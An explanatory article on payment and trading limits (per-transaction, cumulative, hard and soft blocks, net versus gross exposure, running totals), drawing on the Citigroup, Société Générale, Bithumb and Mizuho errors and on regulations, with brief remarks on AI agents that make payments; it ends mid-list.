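# Money limits and dual authorization in payments and trading, and what they imply for AI agents

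## How a payment or an order is authorized, and where a money limit acts

A money limit is a rule that stops, delays or flags a financial instruction when its amount exceeds a set figure. Banks apply such limits to payments, and trading firms apply them to orders for shares and other securities. Many firms add dual authorization, also called the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve an action before it takes effect. These controls exist because people mistype amounts, thieves get hold of passwords, programs malfunction, and money that has left an account is hard to get back. In 2012, a malfunctioning program caused ruinous losses at the American trading firm Knight Capital.

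The question now arises for AI agents because companies have begun to let them start payments. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human input. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". They see the main risk in adaptive systems that make irreversible payments without proper controls, so they would keep an agent's decisions in a separate layer from authorization and settlement.

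### The kinds of limit

A per-transaction limit is the largest amount allowed in one payment or order. Suppose a furniture importer pays one supplier about $40,000 a month and sets this limit at $100,000. If a clerk types $400,000 by mistake, the limit blocks the payment. A cumulative limit is the largest total allowed over a period, or outstanding at one time. With a cumulative limit of $250,000 a day, the importer can make two payments of $99,000 in a day but not a third. An approval threshold is the amount above which a payment or order is still allowed, but someone other than the initiator must approve it. With a threshold of $25,000, the clerk can pay the stationery bill without approval, but the finance manager must approve the supplier's invoice.

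How much a limit stops depends on who can override it. A hard block is a limit that the person or program giving the instruction cannot override, so the $400,000 payment fails whatever the clerk clicks. A soft block is a warning that stops an instruction until the person giving it confirms. A payment of $90,000 to a supplier that normally gets $40,000 might trigger this warning, and the clerk can press "continue" whether or not they have read it.

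Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms, draws the same distinction in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading arm. There, a hard block is one that an individual trader cannot override, though the firm may still be able to. *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, an article of the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, lets a firm go ahead with an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorize it, so the decision no longer rests with the trader.

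### From instruction to settlement

The importer's payment begins when the clerk enters the supplier's account number and the amount in accounting software or on the bank's website. This instruction is the payment order. The bank then authenticates the order by checking, typically with a password, a one-time code or a cryptographic key, that it really comes from the importer. Authorization is a separate check of whether the clerk may make the payment, since a genuine clerk may lack the authority to pay $40,000 alone. The software compares the amount with the limits and the approval threshold and, if necessary, holds the payment for the manager. Finally, the bank releases the payment by sending it into the system that connects banks.

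One such system is FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's round-the-clock instant payment service. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) divide the rest of the payment process into four stages.

1. Validation. FedNow checks the message's signature and format, confirms that its identifier is new, and compares the amount with the network's per-transaction limit, or with the sending bank's own limit if that is lower. It can also apply cumulative limits to an account, counting either the number of payments or their total value within a chosen period. A bank that signs up to send payments gets three value limits of this sort by default.
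2. Response. The supplier's bank accepts the payment, rejects it, or accepts it "without posting". In the last case the money still moves between the banks, but the supplier's bank can hold it back from the supplier while it investigates, normally until midnight on the next business day.
3. Settlement. FedNow records a debit to the account through which the importer's bank settles at the Federal Reserve and a credit to the account of the supplier's bank. With that record the payment is final.
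4. Notification. Both banks receive confirmation within seconds, and after an ordinary acceptance the supplier's bank makes the money available at once.

FedNow payments move quickly enough that the Federal Reserve Banks ask a sender to wait only 25 seconds before inquiring about a missing one. During validation, FedNow allows a set time for the check against cumulative limits. If the check takes longer, FedNow skips it, logs a warning and continues, so the payment can still settle. The designers apparently preferred a missed check to a late payment. A bank that relies on these limits as a hard block must therefore accept that they are occasionally not applied, and it can find out only afterwards, from a report or a query.

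Under American law, the importer's right to cancel a payment narrows once its bank accepts the order, which a bank that passes a payment on does by sending its own matching order to the next bank. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a section of that state's commercial code, makes a cancellation effective if it reaches the bank early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting. After that, the importer needs the bank's agreement, or a payment system rule that makes agreement unnecessary, and the bank must also cancel the order it sent onward. Once the supplier's bank has accepted, the payment can be canceled only if the order was unauthorized or contained one of three mistakes: a duplicate payment, a payee with no right to the money, or an amount greater than the payee was entitled to receive. The clerk's extra zero would qualify as the third mistake,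 so the law would allow a cancellation, but the bank wouldn't have to agree to it. Unless the parties or the system's rules provide otherwise, the importer must cover the bank's losses and expenses, including legal fees.

FedNow's own procedure is even weaker. The importer's bank can send a return request, ordinarily within 60 days of settlement, and the other bank may return all of the money, return part of it, or refuse. Payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for same-day transfers, are also final. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, its official interpretation of the governing rules, the credit to the receiving bank is "final and irrevocable when made". This finality does not determine who is entitled to the money, and the commentary leaves room for claims under the law of mistake and restitution. But a claim protects the sender less well than stopping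 the payment before it leaves, particularly if the recipient has emptied the account.

For a single payment, nearly every useful limit therefore acts before settlement, and most act before release. These limits are applied in the importer's software, the bank's system or the network's validation. A limit can hardly act during settlement, because an instant payment settles in full or not at all. After settlement, a bank that monitors payments may notice an odd pattern, ask for the money back and stop the next payment.

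### From the trader's screen to the exchange

A large share order takes longer to carry out, which gives limits more places to act. The trader enters it in an order management system, the program a trading desk uses to write and track orders. From there it can go to an algorithm that splits this parent order into smaller child orders. One common algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price and spreads the child orders over the day so that a large order does not hit the market all at once. A program called a smart order router then sends each child order to an exchange or another venue, which matches it with a buyer or seller.

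Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traced one order along this path in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup Global Markets, the same London firm. On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value. The system produced 349 orders with a notional value (full face value) of $444 billion.

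| Point on the path | What happened there | Orders | Notional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order management system, before release | Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Entry to the algorithmic trading system | The system refused orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| During execution | Automatic controls suspended orders | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open to execution | No control intervened before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

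The trader cancelled the remaining sell orders about fourteen minutes after sending them, but exchanges had already filled $1.4 billion of the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks in the first row are pre-trade controls, automatic checks on an order before it reaches the market. Citigroup had set them at $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock. It also had soft blocks, at $50 million for a single order and $100 million for the whole basket, but the trader overrode them. Some of the controls in the third row suspended orders that came too fast, and another suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% from where it stood when the order arrived. These controls detect a mistake by its effects, after some of the damage is done. The algorithm's spreading of each order across the day probably helped as much as any of these controls, because it had sold only $1.4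 billion of the $189 billion it was instructed to sell when somebody noticed.

An exchange can also impose a per-transaction limit. The PRA recounts that in May 2018 Citigroup tried to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company simultaneously, at the closing price, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They discovered the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase moved the price, which reverted the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Nothing was wrong with the limit, but nobody had planned what to do after a rejection, so two orders that would have offset each other became a losing position.

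The FCA sorts Citigroup's controls into preventative ones, which stop or suspend an order, and detective ones, which alert someone to it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly divides controls by when they act. It calls for controls before an order goes to a trading venue, real-time alerts during trading, and checks on the firm's market and credit risk afterwards.

On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's software raised 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million, but the desk covering for absent colleagues escalated none of them. A second monitoring team sent an email at 09:31, about twenty minutes after the trader had spotted the error on a risk screen and cancelled the orders. In a fast market, an alert is useful only if somebody with the authority to act reads it, understands it and responds within minutes, whereas a hard block stops the order automatically.

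A firm also can't ordinarily cancel an order once it has been executed. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, a facility known as a kill switch. But once an exchange fills a child order, the firm has a trade on its books and can ordinarily get out only by trading the other way at whatever price the market then offers. The later checks in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the same regulation, include continuous monitoring of the firm's exposure and a comparison of its trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. These checks can reveal a bad trade and prevent another.

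### Error and fraud

Limits are meant to contain both honest error and fraud. Payments law also addresses both: the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2014) defines a security procedure as one that a bank and its customer agree on to verify that a payment order is the customer's or to detect error in it. According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's London desk lacked, would have stopped the mistaken order entirely and reduced the risk of deliberate abuse of the system.

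A single limit can do both jobs because it only compares an amount with a set figure, regardless of the reason for the amount. Authentication, by contrast, checks who sent the instruction, and both a thief with a stolen password and a tired clerk with a valid one will pass. A limit caps the importer's loss. If its cumulative limit of $250,000 a day is a hard block, and the importer takes three days to notice that something is wrong, it can lose at most $750,000 in that time, whether the cause is a burgled account, a dishonest employee, or a faulty program that pays one invoice over and over.

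A limit caps the loss from both mistakes and theft, but it catches mistakes more reliably. An extra zero makes a payment ten times larger, which will usually put it over any sensible per-transaction limit. A thief who knows that the limit is $100,000 can request $99,000 repeatedly until the total reaches the cumulative limit. The difference is greater with soft blocks, because a warning may well alert an inattentive clerk, but a thief will simply confirm the payment. Neither hard nor soft blocks will stop a payment of $40,000, the usual amount, to the wrong account, so someone has to check the payee.

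## What the amount in a limit measures

A firm can compare an ordinary dollar payment directly with a limit. For shares, bonds, cryptocurrency or a signed contract, it first has to decide what to count, and the same position can be small by one measure and very large by another.

### Five measures of one portfolio

The simplest measure is units, the number of shares, contracts or coins. Notional value, the full face value, is usually the units multiplied by the price. Gross exposure adds the sizes of all positions, bought and sold. Net exposure is what remains after the firm offsets bought positions against sold ones. Possible loss is an estimate of what a position would lose in a stated bad case, such as a 30% fall in price.

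Suppose a small fund holds four positions. It has bought shares in one airline and sold a rival's shares short, meaning it sold borrowed shares that it must buy back later, and it loses money if their price rises. It has also bought shares in a small mining company and some short-dated government bonds. The fund assumes that in a bad case, prices would move against it by 30% for the airlines, 50% for the mining company and 1% for the bonds. It limits each position to 20,000 units, $1 million of notional value and $100,000 of possible loss.

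| Position | Units | Price | Notional value | Possible loss | Limit breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A, bought | 5,000 | $100 | $500,000 | $150,000 | Possible loss |
| Airline B, sold short | 4,800 | $100 | $480,000 | $144,000 | Possible loss |
| Mining company, bought | 40,000 | $2 | $80,000 | $40,000 | Units |
| Government bonds, bought | 1,200 | $1,000 | $1,200,000 | $12,000 | Notional value |

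Each position breaches one limit and stays within the other two. The limit on units stops the smallest position, only because its shares are cheap, and the limit on notional value stops the safest one.

Across the whole portfolio, the fund has bought $1.78 million and sold $480,000. Its gross exposure is the sum, $2.26 million, and its net exposure is the difference, $1.3 million. The fund would therefore breach a gross limit of $2 million but stay within a net limit of $1.5 million.

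How well the net figure reflects the fund's risk depends on whether the two share prices move together. If fuel becomes expensive and both shares fall by 30%, the fund loses $150,000 on Airline A and gains $144,000 on Airline B, a net loss of $6,000. But if Airline A gets into trouble and Airline B takes over its passengers, A's shares could fall by 30% while B's rise by 30%, and the fund would lose $294,000. Estimating the possible loss requires a similar guess about how prices will move. A short sale also has no maximum loss, because a share price can rise without limit.

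Another weakness of net exposure is that adding a trade can reduce it. If somebody adds a fake $1.3 million sale to the records, the fund's net exposure drops to zero, while its gross exposure rises to $3.56 million.

### Net exposure at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, used invented trades of this kind to hide positions worth tens of billions of euros. *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inquiry, counts 947 fictitious trades that offset his real ones.

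Kerviel's desk at Société Générale had a risk limit of €125 million on its net position. The bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) gives a sensible reason for measuring net exposure. Arbitrage traders buy one set of securities and sell a very similar set at a slightly different price, so the two largely offset each other. Because the price difference is small, the traders need large notional amounts to earn much, and a tight gross limit would have made the business impossible.

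Kerviel instead bet on the direction of the market. He traded futures on share indices, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a set price on a later date, and hid his positions by recording imaginary trades in the opposite direction. His hidden position was around €850 million on 24 January 2007, €5.6 billion by the end of March and €28 billion by the end of June. He closed it in August, built another that reached €30 billion by 31 October, and closed that too. His hidden profit for the year was €1.5 billion. Then, between 2 and 18 January 2008, he built up a position of €49 billion, or 392 times the desk's limit. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his 2007 profit.

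The desk's manager compared the net position with the limit, and the inspectors had no complaint about how he did it. In October 2007 the risk department reported a limit breach of €10 million, because Kerviel had left positions in three companies' shares uncovered overnight. His hidden index position, which reached €30 billion a week later, did not count towards the limit.

The fictitious trades stayed on the books because nobody outside the bank had to confirm them immediately. Kerviel gave some of them a distant start date, since banks confirm such trades only a few days before they take effect. For others, he named a subsidiary as the counterparty (the other side of the trade), whose positions the bank reconciled with its own once a month. He also entered some with a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a counterparty's name. He cancelled the trades before a check was due and entered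 new ones.

The bank had no control on positions with a high nominal value, and the inspectors thought such a control would probably have exposed the fraud. A gross limit counts fictitious trades as well as real ones, so the fictitious trades Kerviel used to hide his position would have made it look twice as large.

Such a limit also seems to have been workable. Much of Kerviel's declared profit supposedly came from arbitrage in competitors' warrants. In the second half of 2007, the desk's trades of this kind totaled €916 million in notional value and earned about €5.5 million. The limit would have had to allow for the desk's other business, but Kerviel would have exceeded even a gross limit of €5 billion by the end of March 2007. A limit on possible loss would probably have failed, because the bank's risk calculations included the fictitious trades.

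Société Générale had an obvious interest in saying it had been deceived, but the presiding judge at Kerviel's trial explained the limit the same way. According to Next Finance's *Proces Kerviel Donnez votre avis*, the judge said that the bank calculated the €125 million limit on net commitments and could not tell real trades from fictitious ones. Kerviel's lawyers planned to stress that the bank had failed to react to overruns of several billion euros from the middle of 2007.

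The bank's accountants finally uncovered the fraud while calculating the capital the bank needed in case a counterparty defaulted. In early January 2008 Kerviel had changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from the subsidiary to an outside broker, and the figure for this broker was far too high. The accountants questioned Kerviel for several days, and he named another bank as the true counterparty. A colleague suggested phoning that bank, and the call revealed that the trades did not exist.

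### Units at Bithumb and typed prices at Mizuho

On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a large South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won while paying out prizes from a promotion. The prizes ranged from 2,000 won, a little over a dollar, to 50,000 won, so people owed 2,000 won received 2,000 bitcoin. Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, reports that 249 customers were credited with a total of 620,000 bitcoin. An early account, Financial News' *Bithumb’s ‘60 Trillion Won Bitcoin’ Misallocation Incident* (2026), reported that 695 people received 2,000 bitcoin each, but that would total 1.39 million.

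If only the unit was wrong, the whole promotion should have cost 620,000 won, or about $400. DigitalToday (2026) valued the bitcoin at 60.76 trillion won. A limit on the number alone would have treated both payouts the same, since the employee would have typed the same figures for each. A limit in won would have stopped the bitcoin payout, provided the program converted bitcoin to won at the market price.

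Bithumb could also have compared the payout with its holdings. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, it owned 175 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2025 and held another 42,619 for customers. It credited customers by changing a number in its database, without moving any coins, so it could credit over fourteen times as many as it had. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb CEO Lee Jaewon Says He Sincerely Apologizes to the Public* reports that the chief executive acknowledged that no check compared the payout with the exchange's holdings. The broker Samsung Securities had made a similar mistake in 2018, when an employee entered a dividend of 1,000 won per share as 1,000 shares and credited staff with 2.8 billion shares that did not exist.

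A second approver might have noticed the mistake. Bithumb's chief executive told a parliamentary inquiry on 11 February that the exchange had previously required several approvals but had left out that step while upgrading its operating system. He also agreed that the exchange could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoin by mistake, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). DigitalToday's *Bithumb says assistant manager approved 60 trillion won mispayment* reports that an assistant manager approved the payout and that Bithumb had made two erroneous payouts before.

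Other Korean exchanges had similar weaknesses. Regulators inspected the country's five major exchanges afterwards, and 채 (2026), in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, reports that four of them made such payouts on one person's approval. Four had no automatic comparison with the planned payout. The Financial Services Commission announced in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) that exchanges would have to block any payout whose unit or quantity differed from the plan, have a third party cross-check payments entered by staff, and require more approvals for larger amounts. The approval rule will work only if the exchange measures the amount properly. If Bithumb had required a second approval above 10 million won, but its software had compared that threshold with the bare number 620,000, the assistant manager could still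 have acted alone.

Converting units into money doesn't help if the person placing the order also types the price. On 8 December 2005 a client of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share of J-Com, a recruitment company, for ¥610,000. An employee swapped the two figures and offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. Price times quantity is ¥610,000 for both orders, so a notional limit based on the typed figures would treat them as identical.

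J-Com was trading for the first time that day, so it had no previous closing price. But it had an offering price, also ¥610,000, at which the shares Mizuho offered were worth ¥372 billion. A limit on units would have worked too, since the order was for more than 41 times the number of J-Com shares in existence (The Japan Times, *Mizuho Securities mars J-Com's market debut*, 2005). Mizuho's staff ignored warnings from the computer system, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun (2005), so the checks that produced them were only soft blocks.

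These cases all suggest that a limit needs a value the firm computes independently of what somebody typed. The price can come from the market or, for a new share, from the offering. The unit can come from an approved payout plan, and the largest plausible quantity from a record of how many shares or coins exist. Kerviel had typed in an entire offsetting trade, so the firm would have needed a confirmation directly from the counterparty. A document forwarded by the trader is not enough, because Kerviel forged emails from counterparties.

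An independent value can also be wrong. The market price of a rarely traded token may be days old, or may be accurate for a sale of ten tokens but collapse if somebody tries to sell a million. If a program cannot find a reliable price, it should hold the order for a person to review, because letting it through would mean applying no limit when the amount is most uncertain.

### Face value and loss

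Even a correctly computed notional value gives little idea of how much a firm will lose. Across five failures, the loss ranged from 0.03% to 13% of the notional value.

| Case | Notional value | Loss | Loss as a share of notional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bithumb, 2026 | 60.76 trillion won credited | Up to about 15.5 billion won | 0.03% |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4 billion sold | $48 million | 3.4% |
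| Knight Capital, 2012 | $6.65 billion in positions | $460 million | 6.9% |
| Mizuho, 2005 | ¥372 billion ordered | ¥40.7 billion | 11% |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €49 billion in positions | €6.4 billion | 13% |

The Bithumb figure combines the 2.5 billion won that the exchange paid in compensation, according to Lee, with 125 bitcoin, worth about 13 billion won, that it had not recovered three days after the mistake. The loss was small relative to the mistake because nearly all the coins existed only in the exchange's own database. Bithumb blocked withdrawals after 35 minutes and reversed 99.7% of the credits the same day.

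The trading firms lost roughly the amount they actually traded multiplied by how far the price moved against them before they closed their positions. The size of the original instruction mattered much less. Citigroup's loss was 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold but only about 0.01% of the $444 billion it had ordered its systems to sell. Mizuho's loss also depended on the exchange. The Tokyo Stock Exchange admitted in *To All Investors And Concerned Parties* (2005) a fault in how its system processed the order's cancellation. But the exchange's daily price limit kept the shares from trading below ¥572,000. A court later ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho ¥10.7 billion in damages, according to InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* (2009).

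A sender who pays a thief can lose the whole amount, because the sender gets no asset to sell in return. A $1 million limit on payments therefore allows a much larger loss than a $1 million limit on purchases of a widely traded share. Setting every limit on possible loss would put the two on a common scale, but any estimate of loss depends on the bad case assumed, and a mistaken order can itself move prices further than anyone assumed.

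Notional value is better for catching mistakes, because the program needs only a quantity and an independent price to calculate it. Possible loss is more useful for deciding how much risk to take on purpose. Like the fund in the example, a firm that uses only notional value will block safe bonds, while a firm that uses only possible loss will rely on a forecast to catch a typing error.

### Commitments that are not yet payments

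A limit that counts only payments misses promises to pay. Suppose the furniture importer lets an AI agent sign up for inventory software at $400 a month. The first payment is $400 either way, but the importer has committed itself to $400 if it can cancel at any time and to $14,400 if the contract runs for three years with no way out. For a subscription, the limit should count everything due before the earliest date the customer can leave, plus any cancellation fee. A contract that charges by usage may have no maximum, which leaves no figure to compare with the limit. In that case the importer should insist on a cap or have a person approve the contract.

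A guarantee is a promise to pay somebody else's debt if they fail to. Signing one requires no payment, and the guarantor may never have to pay, so a limit on payments doesn't count it. If the importer guarantees a supplier's loan of $100,000, the cautious choice is to count the full $100,000, because the importer will owe that much if the supplier defaults on the whole loan.

If a firm gives many guarantees, counting them in full can use up far more of its limit than it is likely to pay. Ten guarantees of $100,000, each with a 2% chance of a claim for the full amount, would use up $1 million of the limit against an expected cost of $20,000. A firm with many unrelated guarantees could reasonably count less than the full amount, but a firm with only one of these guarantees would pay either nothing or the full $100,000.

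Banks make adjustments of this sort for contracts with other financial firms. Société Générale converted its market contracts into "equivalent lending", a common measure of exposure that allowed for offsetting claims and for collateral (assets pledged as security). Kerviel's eight trades were forwards, which are private contracts to trade at a later date, and one accountant put their effect on the bank's capital calculation at €3 billion. When Kerviel learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker, he named a different counterparty, and the figure fell to about €390 million. A bank should therefore allow for collateral or offsetting claims only on the basis of a contract it has checked itself.

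An open order, one that the market has not completely filled, counts as the unfilled quantity times the worst price the order allows. If the importer orders 1,000 shares in a supplier at no more than $50 each, the order counts as $50,000 even if the shares currently trade at $45. Once the broker has bought 600 shares at $48, the importer has spent $28,800 and may still spend $20,000 on the rest, so the total is $48,800. If an order has no maximum price, the firm has to use the current price plus an allowance for a rise.

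The three-year subscription, the guarantee and the share order add up to $163,200, although only $29,200 has left the importer's account after the first month's fee. The software should move each amount from "committed" to "paid" as the money goes out, so that nothing is counted twice. It should not offset an open purchase against an open sale, because one may go through without the other, as happened to Citigroup in 2018. An order should count until the exchange confirms its cancellation. Mizuho's order for 610,000 shares remained a commitment after the broker tried to cancel it.

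## Limits on single payments and on totals over time

The importer, its bank and the payment network can each limit the same $40,000 payment, and it goes through only if it is within the lowest limit. Each sets its limit mainly to protect itself. The importer wants to avoid losing money, and the bank wants to avoid refunding fraud or lending to a customer that can't repay. The network wants no single payment to be larger than its member banks can handle. Central banks let banks overdraw their accounts during the day but limit how much each bank can owe them.

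### Who sets the limits

The two instant payment networks in the United States both now limit each payment to $10 million. The older one, RTP, belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by the country's largest commercial banks. RTP started in 2017 with a limit of $25,000 and reached $10 million in February 2025, according to U.S. Bank. The limit on the other network, FedNow, rose from $1 million to $10 million on 12 November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025).

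A ceiling this high does little to protect an ordinary customer. A Mastercard case study on The Clearing House puts the average RTP payment in April 2026 at just over $4,200, so a payment could be 2,000 times the average and still be within the limit. The useful limits are the lower ones that banks set for their own customers. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*, FedNow's cumulative limits can differ by customer segment, so a bank could limit households to $5,000 a day and manufacturers to $5 million.

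Europe has gone further and dropped its ceiling on instant euro transfers. The maximum was once €100,000, but since October 2025 banks have had to handle virtually any amount, according to Finance Magnates' *Europe's Banks Brace for 24/7 Transfers*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), a bank must let any customer who asks set a daily or per-transaction maximum for instant transfers, and must refuse an order that would exceed it. Other customers have only whatever limit the bank sets. The European Banking Authority, in a reply published as EBA (2026), cites guidance that a bank's own limit must be the same for instant and ordinary transfers.

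The customer can also change or lift the limit at any time, with immediate effect. This helps someone buying a car on a Sunday, but it also lets a thief who has taken over the online account raise the limit. A planned Payment Services Regulation would close much of this gap. Under the compromise text from the Council of the EU, a bank would have to authenticate the customer before raising a limit, notify them at once, and wait four hours before an increase made remotely takes effect. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change would take effect only after the existing delay had passed. The protection depends on the customer reading the notification within four hours, so it will be weaker while they are asleep. The regulation is also not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote (Berryman 2026, *Two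 EU sites, two clocks*).

### How a running total works

To enforce a per-transaction limit, a program only has to compare each payment with the limit. A cumulative limit also requires a record of earlier payments, and most of its weaknesses come from how the program keeps that record. The program stores the time and amount of each payment and follows these steps for every new request.

1. Convert the amount into the currency of the limit.
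2. Add up the payments already recorded in the window, which is the period the limit covers. Include payments that the program has approved but the bank hasn't yet settled.
3. Add the new amount. If the sum exceeds the limit, reject the request or hold it for a person.
4. Otherwise, record the new payment before releasing it. Steps 2 to 4 must run as one indivisible operation, since two simultaneous requests could otherwise both use the same remaining amount.
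5. If the payment fails, delete the record.

A payment of *x* passes if *x* + *S* ≤ *L*, where *L* is the limit and *S* is the sum of the payments recorded in the current window.

The window can follow the calendar, so the total resets at midnight, or it can roll, so it covers the 24 hours before each new request. Suppose somebody tries to send $1,000 three times from an account with a limit of $1,000 a day.

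| Time of request | Total under a calendar-day limit | Total under a rolling 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 23:58 | $1,000, passes | $1,000, passes |
| Tuesday, 00:02 | $1,000, passes | $2,000, fails |
| Tuesday, 23:59 | $2,000, fails | $1,000, passes |

With the calendar limit, $2,000 leaves the account in four minutes. The rolling limit blocks the second payment because the first is only four minutes old, and it allows the third because by then the first is more than 24 hours old.

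The same effect raises the importer's maximum loss over three days. With a limit of $250,000 a day, the maximum is still $750,000 if the limit applies to a rolling window. If it applies to calendar days, a thief who starts just before midnight on Monday and continues for 72 hours can use the allowances for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and take $1 million.

Rolling windows have drawbacks too. The program must store every payment in the window, whereas a calendar limit needs only a running total and a date. Customers also find a rolling limit harder to predict. If a company's weekly limit is just large enough for its payroll, and it pays its staff at 10:00 one Friday and tries to pay them at 9:30 the next, the second payroll will fail because the first is still inside the window. For a limit meant to contain theft, the nuisance is probably worth accepting.

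A program that enforces a spending limit should match each refund to the original payment. Suppose the limit is $1,000 a day and a supplier refunds $600 today for something bought last week. Last week's payment is outside the one-day window, so today's allowance should stay at $1,000. If the program simply subtracted the refund from today's total, the account could send $1,600. A refund of a payment made this morning should restore the allowance, but only once the money has arrived. If a notice of a refund were enough, a dishonest merchant could keep restoring the allowance with false notices, much as Kerviel's invented trades kept his net position low.

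### Small payments without authentication

Some running totals restart when the customer proves their identity, whatever the time of day. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning at least two independent proofs, such as a password and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this for small payments. A remote payment, such as an online purchase, qualifies if it is no more than €30 and either the previous payments since the last authentication add up to no more than €100 or there have been no more than five of them. For contactless payments in shops, the amounts are €50 and €150, again with a count of five. The bank can choose whether to use the total or the count, and the European Banking Authority suggests that it choose at the outset and apply the same test throughout.

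The €100 test covers only previous payments, so the real maximum is higher. A thief with stolen card details can spend €30 three times and then €10, reaching €100, and the next €30 payment still passes, for a total of €130. If the bank limits the number of payments instead, the sixth payment passes because only five came before it, and the thief can spend €180. The limit on total contactless spending allows €200 for the same reason.

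The loss also depends on how many counters there are. The EBA requires a single count for the account holder and anyone authorized to use the account, but a separate one for each payment instrument. Somebody who steals the details of three cards could therefore spend €390 under the €100 test. A counter shared by all instruments would reduce that loss, but it can increase the loss from a lost phone, as a question submitted to the EBA points out. If a customer doesn't notice the phone is missing and authenticates a payment on another device, the shared counter returns to zero and whoever has the phone can go on spending. With separate counters, authenticating on another device doesn't reset the lost phone's counter.

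These amounts still applied in late 2026. The planned Payment Services Regulation would require the EBA to submit new draft exemptions within a year of its entry into force, so the amounts may change.

Britain has its own version for remote payments, with limits of £25 for a single payment and £85 or five payments in total (FCA, *Article 16 Low-value transactions*, 2021). For contactless cards, the FCA removed the £100 cap on a single payment on 19 March 2026, along with the rule that a customer must enter a PIN after £300 or five taps, according to FStech's *FCA contactless limit removal takes effect*. Banks with strong fraud controls can now set their own limits. Most of the providers White asked were not offering higher limits at launch (*Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the FCA wants firms to consider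 letting customers choose a personal limit, and that it treats a significant rise in fraud as a sign that a firm may be using the exemption improperly.

### Money still outstanding

Other totals count how much someone owes at a given moment. One example comes from ACH, the American network that processes payroll, bills and other payments in batches. Nacha, the association that writes its rules, requires a bank to set an exposure limit for each business that originates ACH payments through it. The bank must review the limit periodically, enforce it, and monitor the business's payments and returns over several settlement dates.

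The bank needs this limit because it can end up paying for its customer. Suppose a business submits an $80,000 payroll file on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the bank collects the money for both on Wednesday. By Tuesday evening the bank is exposed to $160,000, although neither file exceeds $80,000. The risk lasts longer when a business collects money from others. Suppose a gym collects $50,000 in membership fees by ACH each month. Its members generally have 60 days to dispute a debit as unauthorized, so if the gym spends the money and closes, its bank could face returns of about $100,000. It's unlikely that every member would dispute every fee, so the bank can reasonably count less than the full amount, but it has to count more than the latest file.

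A bank that sends payments before it receives others may overdraw its account at the Federal Reserve for part of the day, which is called a daylight overdraft. The Federal Reserve's Policy on Payment System Risk limits this overdraft to a multiple of the bank's capital, called the net debit cap. The multiples have ranged from 0.4 for banks that need little credit to 2.25 for those in the highest category. Banks can overdraw more if they pledge collateral.

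A bank with $400 million of capital and a multiple of 1.125 has a cap of $450 million. If it starts the day at zero, sends $300 million and receives $200 million, it owes $100 million and can send another $350 million. Over the day it might send several billion dollars without ever owing more than $450 million. The cap limits the Federal Reserve's losses if the bank fails, but it does little to stop a thief from emptying a customer's account.

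Like Kerviel's limit, the cap applies to a net figure, but the Federal Reserve records the incoming payments in its own books, so a bank can't invent them. The Reserve Banks usually check compliance afterwards, but they can monitor a risky bank in real time and reject payments that would take it over its cap.

### The largest possible loss

The amount a customer can lose before somebody intervenes depends on the per-transaction limit *p*, the cumulative limit *L* for each time window, and the money available in the account, *B*. It also depends on the number of payments *n* that a thief or a faulty program can make before someone stops it, and the number of windows *k* over which those payments occur.

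- With only a per-transaction limit, the largest loss is *n* × *p*, or *B* if that is smaller.
- With only a cumulative limit, it is *k* × *L*, or *B* if that is smaller.
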